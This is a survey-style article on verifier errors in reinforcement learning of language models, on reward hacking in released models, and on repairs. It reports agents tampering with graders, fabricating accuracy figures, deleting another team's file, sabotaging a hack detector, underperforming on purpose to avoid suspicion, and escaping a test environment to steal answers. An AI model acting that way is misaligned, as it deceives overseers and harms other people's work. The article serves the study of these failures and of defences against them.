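An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the prompt or the output, such as a keyword. Gupta and Joshi (2026) use this distinction in *Checking the Checkers* to compare 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, and conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

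Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, provide a theory for random errors in a pass-or-fail reward. It depends on one number:

$$J = \text{share of correct outputs accepted} - \text{share of wrong outputs accepted}$$

On average, a correct output earns $J$ more than a wrong one. (The selection error between a correct and a wrong output is $(1-J)/2$, so a coin toss corresponds to $J = 0$.) In the simplest case, where the policy can give one correct or one wrong answer, the probability $w$ of the wrong answer changes under GRPO at the rate

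$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of change. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, and noise only slows this. If $J$ is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

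Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems and randomly changing the test results. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The results after 1,410 steps are averages over five runs:

| $J$ | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
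| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory. The theory also predicts that noisy training eventually catches up, but this remains untested because the noisier runs were still well behind when they ended. If training uses a KL penalty, the theory predicts that noisy training never fully catches up, because the penalty's pull towards the original model balances a weaker push towards correct answers.

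At the same $J$ of 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. The formula suggests this is partly because rewards vary more at the start when most wrong programs pass, so GRPO divides by a larger standard deviation and makes smaller updates. With unlimited rollouts per prompt, learning would start about 2.3 times as fast with a verifier that rejects correct programs as with one that accepts wrong ones. The experiment's groups of eight would reduce this advantage, because most groups would contain no passing program.

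### Errors that a policy can learn to repeat

A systematic error can change $J$ during training. Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts any wrong answer containing the word "python". If one wrong answer in a thousand contains the word at the start of training, $J$ is 0.999. If the policy then learns to add the word to every answer, the checker accepts all its wrong answers and $J$ drops to zero.

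Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues tested an error of this kind. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the accepted phrase was the opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a version of the error that worked only half the time, understandably, since a correct answer always earned the reward.

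Other systematic errors give the policy little to learn. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the natural gaps in the tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps, using either the original tests or the extra ones as the reward, with five runs of each, and fixed the main analysis before seeing the results.

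The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new problems, the two versions of the model differed by only 0.20 points, and the statistical upper limit on the harm was 0.75 points. This is reassuring, although training improved the models by only about two points, so the harm could still be a third of the gain.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rollouts that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. Only 48% were definitely wrong programs. Most of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty. For example, some tests rejected correct code or used invalid inputs.

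In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to suspect code. The share of such groups did not grow during training, however. Zhang found that untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, and that the wrong programs which passed were often different from one another, so training had no single trick to reinforce. Two other small models trained for 800 steps also showed no growth, though for one of them the test could easily have missed a modest rise. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still find a trick that works on many problems.

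### Errors shared across prompts

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolated the effect of a trick that works across problems. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong two-digit answer. In some runs, the wrong answer was different for every problem. In others, several or all problems shared the same wrong answer. The verifier had the same number of errors in every run.

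Before training, the hacked share was 12.8%. It fell to 2.5% when the reward accepted a different error on each problem. When the reward accepted the same error on every problem, the share averaged 16.0% with an exactly calculated gradient, but this average depended heavily on one run, and five of the ten runs ended below the starting level. With ordinary sampled GRPO, the share rose to nearly 80%.

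The effect arises because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Suppose the verifier accepts 11 as the answer to 7 × 8 and rejects it on every other problem. Rewarding 11 on 7 × 8 makes that answer more likely, but each time the model answers 11 to another problem, the update makes 11 less likely on 7 × 8 too. If the verifier accepts 11 on every problem, those opposing updates disappear. In a simplified version of the theory, the shared weights favour the error when the fraction of prompts on which it is accepted is greater than the model's overall pass rate. An error accepted on a quarter of prompts could therefore become more common while 10% of outputs pass, and less common once half of them do. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing the error no longer mattered.

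They also compared two ways of fixing a verifier that accepted one shared error and one separate error per problem. Both fixes removed the same number of errors. Removing the shared error left accuracy 8 percentage points higher than removing the separate ones, and 38 points higher at a larger learning rate. The verifier's reward was above 97% in every case, so a developer could not have used it to tell which fix was better.

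Li and colleagues suggest this could explain why leaky tests did no measurable harm in Zhang's experiment, while a trick that works on every task, such as editing the test file, can spread quickly. They have not tested this on a language model. Their model has about 100,000 parameters, and at the largest learning rates even the separate errors grew.

### Where the findings still conflict

Some studies in the survey by Gupta and Joshi conclude that imperfect verifiers are good enough, while others conclude that noisy data is destructive. They disagree largely because they test different kinds of errors. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. Another study replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, which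 rewarded the mistakes the model tends to make. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of replaced answers rose.

Even random errors can differ in their effects. In one study, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Judging by the average $J$, reversing whole groups should have done more damage. It did less, probably because a group of failures still has equal rewards when all of them are reversed, so the model learns nothing from it, whereas if only one is reversed, that failure is counted as the group's only pass and gets the largest possible advantage.

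Differences between models are harder to explain. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the apparent tolerance of noise may be partly specific to Qwen models.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Qwen models can even improve on rewards that contain no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and measured the change in its MATH-500 score:

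| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Wrong answers used as the reference | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Required format only | 13.8 |

If we treat the random-reward gain as a baseline, information about correctness added only 7.7 of the 29.1 points. The rest must have come from abilities the model already had or answers it had already seen. A large improvement on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is accurate.

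Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often did not show these gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated part of the experiment and found that random and wrong rewards did little for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version of the same Qwen model with further training, gained only slightly. Rad and colleagues' runs with $J = 0$ also tested random rewards, and their Qwen model improved by only 0.6 points at programming. Their larger gains at higher values of $J$ are therefore better evidence that the model learned something from the reward itself.

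Shao and colleagues attribute the random-reward gains to GRPO's clipping. Suppose clipping limits each change in a word's probability to 20%. A probability of 0.9 can't rise that much without exceeding 1, so clipping never blocks an increase, but it can block a decrease. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code without running it, and the share of answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90%.

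The competing explanation is memorisation. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. This would explain the benchmark scores without any improvement in mathematical ability, but it does not rule out that clipping also contributes.

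*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping account, arguing that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the prompt also matters. It trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of text, either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The results differed sharply, although neither prompt contained a problem. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so prior ability also influences results in models other than Qwen.

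## How often trained models game their tasks, and how the habit spreads

Most of the experiments described so far used small models that researchers trained for the experiment. Companies train the models they release on a mixture of outcome rewards, human feedback and other data. Several groups now test how often these released models game the tasks they are given, and other groups have examined whether a model that learns to game one task also behaves worse on different tasks.

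### Rates in released models

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. On average across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

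Cheating in this test includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of compiled software. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. An agent can do such harm without exploiting any flaw in the scoring, so the test covers more than reward hacking in the narrow sense.

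*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) looked only for exploits of the evaluation. It tested thirteen models on data processing, log analysis and similar tasks, all of which could be solved honestly. A program logged every command and file access and flagged six kinds of exploit, such as reading the grader's own files or inventing an intermediate result to skip a step. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50 MB log for certain entries. It instead copied the answers from a precomputed file that the instructions did not mention. The answers were correct, but the run still counted as an exploit. In another task, DeepSeek's R1-Zero was supposed to train a model. It read the program that would check its work, found that the program never loaded the model, and submitted an empty file along with made-up accuracy figures.

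These are the exploit rates for six of the models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder versions had the same loopholes, but successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, although the rise for each Claude model was too small to be significant on its own. Exploits were also much more common when the models had to complete chains of five or more tasks than in shorter chains. The fifth task was the first whose result the models could not check themselves.

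The smallest figures should be read with caution because they don't match the described sample sizes. Thaman describes 60 separately scored steps per model in each of four task families, plus 35 chains per model. A single exploit in a family would therefore give a rate above 1%, but the reported rates for DeepSeek-V3 are between 0.4% and 0.8% in every family. This discrepancy is far too small to explain the gap between V3 and R1-Zero.

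*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes tasks outside programming. In one of its eight settings, a customer service agent has to send every customer a link for rating its performance, and it games the task if it withholds the link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a third, the model has to summarise several articles, one of which is an empty file, and it games the task if it invents a summary for that file. Grok 4 had the highest average rate of gaming, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

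Some of this behaviour may come from unclear instructions. When the researchers told the models to skip any task they could not solve, invented summaries fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. A similar instruction worked less well for programming problems with a faulty test.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and seven leading agents took them in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid methods also did little, lowering the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid.

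Models can also cheat by attacking systems outside the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the tactics seen in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) cybersecurity evaluations included attacks on the computer hosting the model. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. It used a language model to review the runs, and treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss some cases. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

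### What reinforcement learning contributes

None of these rates shows that outcome rewards caused the behaviour. A model may have learned a trick from human-written text or another model's examples, and a more capable model can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss. Training against cheating also lowers the rate in some models. AISI concludes that cheating depends substantially on training methods, including alignment training, and not on capability alone.

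Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning gives better evidence. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four such pairs of models with public weights, and the later model gamed its tasks more often in every pair. The relative increase ranged from 32% for OLMo 3 to 170%, which would raise a rate from 10% to 27%. The increase averaged 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. Most of the models had trained on mathematics and programming, so gaming increased most in a kind of task they had practised.

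Even these pairs do not isolate the effect of outcome rewards. Some of the later models had also trained on reward models, and OLMo 3 had trained on preference comparisons between the two versions. Some of the earlier models were too weak to get far enough in the summary task to have a chance to cheat. The researchers also could not tell how much of the increase came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning it taught.

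A similar objection applies to the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero. Both started from the same pretrained model, but V3 then trained mainly on worked examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's higher rate could come from the outcome rewards, the lack of examples of good conduct, or both. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational.

Models also gamed their tasks slightly more when they reasoned more at the time of use. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested at two levels of reasoning effort gamed more at the higher level, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. GPT-5 Mini also gamed the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues more at higher effort.

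### How a few bad examples can seed the habit

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before starting reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues showed that a few cheats among those solutions can be enough to teach the model reward hacking.

Each puzzle gives the model some numbers to combine into a target. The model receives the puzzle in one file and the test in another, and can edit both. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that any answer passes. A separate program checked the arithmetic against the original puzzle, so the researchers knew the true reward for every output.

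The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated without being asked when it could not find an answer. They kept the solutions that passed the test, as many developers would. Of the 15,599 they kept, fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) were cheats.

Without these examples, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. With them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a hacking rate of 96%, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20% and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

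The hacking rate also depended on the share of cheats. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model given 2,000 examples, the rate levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were cheats. It reached roughly 50% when 10% or 20% were cheats.

The habit also spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. The models could see up to three of the tests for each problem. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solutions that passed the visible tests, 3% were cheats before any of this training and 38% were afterwards. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. The models typically cheated on these problems by copying expected answers from the visible tests into their code, whereas the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had cheated on the puzzles by rewriting the test. This suggests that training had given the models a general tendency to exploit tests. However,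 a small language model identified the cheats, and its labels agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels.

Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model also solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any of the remedies applied later in training. The filter requires a reliable correctness check, but only once per example.

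EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows that reinforcement learning alone can be slow to produce reward hacking. EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploitable verifier, and added hints to the problem descriptions that let a model work out the verifier's flaw. It tried many forms of reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at the problem with bugs that the tests had missed.

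EleutherAI then fine-tuned larger models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, both GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

The slow learning in EleutherAI's experiments is compatible with how quickly gaming took over in *Countdown-Code*. Every Countdown puzzle had the same weakness, and models had already seen examples that exploited it. In EleutherAI's problems, a trick that worked against one verifier often failed against another. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, an error spread much more readily if the verifier accepted it on every problem.

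### From passing tests to sabotage

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, tested whether learning to game programming tasks leads to more serious misconduct. They taught a pretrained model about some possible hacks, through either invented documents or the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming environments that Anthropic had used for its real models and knew to be exploitable. One hack ended the program early with a success code, so the tests appeared to have passed.

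At about the point in training when the model learned to hack, it also began to do worse on tests of conduct unrelated to passing programming tests. It cooperated with malicious users, and when asked about its goals, it often reasoned about how to hide harmful ones. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of runs. Human-feedback training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

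The researchers had supplied the knowledge of the hacks and chosen environments where the hacks worked, so the experiment shows that this kind of spread can happen, but not how often it does. Thaman cites some independent support from Taylor and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on low-stakes hacks and found that this led to new kinds of hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour.

One remedy was to tell the model, in a single line of the prompt during training, that hacking was acceptable. This reduced the other misconduct by 75% to 90%, even though the model still hacked more than 99% of the time. A model rewarded for breaking rules probably becomes more inclined to break rules in general. If the prompt permits the hack, using it breaks no rule, so the reward no longer strengthens that inclination.

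Researchers call this inoculation prompting, and it also works on harmless habits. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a model trained on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt asked for Spanish, the model learned to use capitals in general but did not learn to answer in Spanish without being asked. Because the prompt already calls for Spanish, training does little to make Spanish the default.

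The method has drawbacks. In *Countdown-Code*, the researchers told the model during training to exploit the loophole, then removed the instruction for testing. Hacking nearly disappeared in the tests, but the model solved far fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Dubiński and colleagues in which inoculated models still generalised badly in some contexts.

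### Do models follow their users or their graders?

A model can also avoid cheating for the wrong reason. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. The boat that circled for points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of reward. A language model can be reward-seeking even when it doesn't cheat, for example if it considers faking a test result and decides against it because a grader would probably notice.

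If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos according to which the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. If $R$ is the share of programs in the first style, the effect of the grader is

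$$R(\text{grader prefers it, leadership does not}) - R(\text{leadership prefers it, grader does not})$$

A positive result means that the model followed the grader more than the leadership. Their preferences must conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might reasonably assume that users shared it. The researchers taught the model these preferences through fine-tuning because it might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

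They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions followed the grader more strongly when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. For conflicts between two of those others, the results changed comparatively little during training.

One evaluation involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

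| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. It became honest when it learned that honesty earned reward, even though the documents said its developers wanted the opposite. It would have scored well on a test that measured only honesty.

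Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack by editing test files. This training raised the grader's average effect on one choice of coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the hacks, so the training seems to have made both models more responsive to graders in general.

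The o3 result comes from a single training run, and the versions tested were not the released model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with public versions of Olmo 3 from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 had the smallest increase in gaming among Nishimura-Gasparian's four pairs, so its training may have encouraged the behaviour less. The method could also explain the difference, because Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make the documents work. They warn that a negative result with a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents were unsuitable.

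### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

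Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task in equal amounts, each with its own loophole. A habit of working out what the grader checks can earn reward throughout training, while a trick for one kind of task can earn it in only 1% of training, so the habit can overtake the individual tricks even if it starts out much rarer. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can likewise start out rarer and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

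Training on more varied tasks is a defence against gaming because it makes any one trick less useful, but it may also strengthen the general habit of studying the grader. The toy model cannot show how strong this effect is in a large model that has also learned from human feedback.

### What a low cheating rate can mean

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% could mean the model has better aims, or it could mean the model is better at predicting what graders will catch. These explanations imply different behaviour when checks are weak or absent.

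Some of Gray Swan's scenarios are relevant here because deleting another team's file is wrong whether or not a scorer would notice. A model that leaves the file alone has passed a harder test than one that leaves a protected scoring program alone, but the model may still suspect that it is being evaluated. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between its grader and its users as a test, and chose the style the users preferred.

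A model can also hide its cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

Reading a model's reasoning only partly helps to detect gaming. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic monitored the model's internal activations during training and found signs that it was taking a grader into account in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. A monitor that reads only the text would miss this awareness, although the awareness is not itself misconduct.

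Comparisons over time are also difficult. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its standard agent setup and detected a higher cheating rate than for any other public model it had tested. Less than six months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have made a large improvement, but METR and Gray Swan used different tasks and definitions, so their figures can't be used to measure it.

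Contrasting documents could test a model with a low cheating rate more directly. If it cheated much more after learning that its grader rewarded cheating and its users objected, its earlier restraint probably depended on what it expected the grader to reward. If the rate stayed low, that would be evidence of better aims, provided the model had absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether the method will keep working, because more capable models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs and suppress the behaviour the test is meant to reveal.

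## Repairs to the reward and their measured effects

A developer who suspects that a policy is gaming its reward has a record of every prompt, output and verdict from the training run. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin prove that this record alone is generally not enough to identify which accepted outputs are wrong. A repair that is guaranteed to remove errors and keep correct work therefore needs information from outside the run, which usually costs money.

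### What the training record cannot show

The two patches for the online shop's empty-basket bug both pass the tests, but one handles only the empty basket and the other catches every error. Suppose two shops train the same model on this bug, with the same tests and random numbers. The first shop is happy with either patch, while the second considers the catch-all patch a serious mistake.

What the shops want does not affect training. Both runs start from the same weights, so they sample the same patches, compute the same rewards and make the same updates, and their records are identical. A monitor that uses only the record must raise an alarm in both shops or in neither. Its chance of detecting the errors in the second shop therefore equals its chance of a false alarm in the first. Running the same tests on more rollouts would not help.

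A third shop could want every error suppressed and consider the narrower patch the mistake. Its record would be the same as the others'. An adjustment that makes the catch-all patch rarer would then remove errors for the second shop but correct outputs for the third. Moya and colleagues use this kind of reversal to prove that no correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct outputs.

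The result concerns a worst-case guarantee, one that must hold for every possible division of the accepted outputs into right and wrong, including the third shop's odd preference. A programmer who knows that hidden errors are dangerous can rule out that preference, and the proof then no longer applies.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Wu and Tang used a few contrasting pairs of sentences to find a pattern in a model's internal activations that accompanied taking shortcuts. Wu and Tang then reduced the advantage of rollouts that showed the pattern strongly. The share of rollouts that hacked fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

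### Auditing a sample of accepted outputs

A more direct source of information is an audit, in which a person or an expensive check decides whether an accepted output is really correct. Moya and colleagues audit a random sample and use the errors they find to correct each training step. In simplified form, the corrected step is

$$\Delta\theta \propto g - \lambda\left(h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

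Here $g$ is the direction that raises the pass rate, $h$ is the direction that makes accepted errors more likely, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The audits are needed only to estimate $h$. If they cover a quarter of the accepted outputs, each error they find counts four times.

Simply moving against $h$ could also make correct outputs rarer, because the same weights produce both the errors and the correct outputs. The fraction in the formula removes the part of $h$ that would change the pass rate. If the verifier accepts all correct work, the share of correct outputs must then rise by as much as the correction reduces the share of errors.

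The team tested this on the task in which a small model replaces digits and the verifier checks only the last two. These are the results on test prompts after 20 rounds, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Accepted outputs audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with the correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
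| GRPO with the correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO with the correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Simpler version, moving against $h$ | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Simpler version, moving against $h$ | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

The simpler version performed about as well as the full correction by the end. The full correction mainly helped early on, with 85.0% of outputs correct after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the simpler version.

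Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs took about 72 labels per run, and auditing all of them took about 293. These numbers are small only because each run produced 320 outputs. If half of R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts had passed, and people had audited a quarter of those for $1 each, the labels would have cost about $660,000, more than three times the computing cost. A longer run might need a smaller share, but this experiment cannot show that.

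The task also suited auditing, because a program supplied perfect labels and the model already used its one trick in more than a third of its outputs. If only 1% of accepted outputs had been errors, 72 random audits would have had about a 50% chance of finding at least one.

Correct feedback can also be too infrequent to prevent a collapse. Egashira and colleagues trained a model with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word, and replaced it with an accurate checker on some training steps. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, using the accurate checker every tenth step meant that learning was delayed rather than permanently stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. The model still produced the word. Another study in the survey trained a model on its own majority answers and obtained true labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented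 collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

### Finding and closing holes in a verifier

A developer can instead improve the check for every output. For code, developers usually keep some tests hidden from the policy and require outputs to pass those as well. The hidden tests also show roughly how often the visible ones accept wrong code, but *Countdown-Code* cautions that failing them is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. A genuine attempt with a bug can fail them too, so a developer who wants to count cases of reward hacking has to examine the code.

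Language models can write extra tests cheaply, but many are defective. In Rajan's study, as Gupta and Joshi report it, 61.9% of the repair tests that a model wrote rejected the developers' own fix. Running each candidate test before adopting it filters out such mistakes. With this safeguard, an automatic loop repaired 9 of 11 hackable tasks for $3.60 in total.

Developers can also search for exploitable flaws before training starts. Rajan describes an earlier project in which one agent attacked tasks set in a computer terminal, a second repaired them and a third tried to solve them. The project found 323 of 1,968 tasks hackable, about one in six. It used a language model to confirm the attacks, and people manually checked 49 environments. Rajan prefers to confirm attacks by running the code, and cites a test in which a language-model judge identified malicious patches with only 55.4% accuracy.

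A search for exploits before training is limited by the attacker's ability. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a training run for groups of agents, describes audits before and during training, and says that the real test came once increasingly capable agents were trying to maximise reward. Over the run, the developers merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. One public environment had returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another had left the correct fix in the project's version history.

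*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that agents downloaded a project's later source files, which already contained the fix. The developers now remove build logs, leftover patches and compiled files that could reveal a solution. They also add alignment data before reinforcement learning, test the environments for exploits in advance and audit them throughout training. If an exploit remains, developers can permit it in the training prompt, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did. This can limit its spread to other misconduct, but the model still learns the hack.

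In Thaman's benchmark, hardening the graders cut exploits from 6.5% of runs to 0.8% with no loss of task success. But the benchmark tested finished models, and a model in training has many more attempts to find any remaining exploits.

Hardening a language model judge has also worked during training. Gupta and Joshi searched for short strings that made the judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned it to reject them. They report that the average number of wrong acceptances during GRPO fell from 655 to 42, and that the hardened judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original. A new search still found strings that fooled the hardened judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

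Making a verifier more accurate on a fixed set of examples can improve the trained policy only slightly. One checker in the survey was far more accurate than the usual mathematical rules, but improved the policy by only 0.8 points. GRPO depends on selection error, the chance that the verifier scores the worse of two outputs higher, among the outputs the policy currently produces.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

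An outcome check gives every failed attempt the same reward, whether it made one slip at the end or never started on the problem. Rewarding intermediate steps can give these attempts different scores, and can also lower the score of a right answer that came from bad reasoning.

Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, compute such rewards with fixed rules. In mathematics, for example, a program checks whether the equations that the policy writes are true. The total reward is

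$$R = wE + (1-w)P$$

where $E$ is the outcome reward and $P$ is a weighted score, between 0 and 1, for the checks passed. Training uses outcomes alone for the first 50 updates, then draws a random $w$ between 0 and 1 for each group. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 60.2%, compared with 57.7% for standard GRPO.

A passed check establishes only the fact it tests. When $w$ is 0.3, a wrong answer that passes every step check earns 0.7, while a right answer that fails them all earns 0.3. A higher $w$ prevents this reversal, but it makes no difference when every rollout in a group has the same outcome. The term $wE$ then cancels, and dividing by the standard deviation also removes the factor $1-w$:

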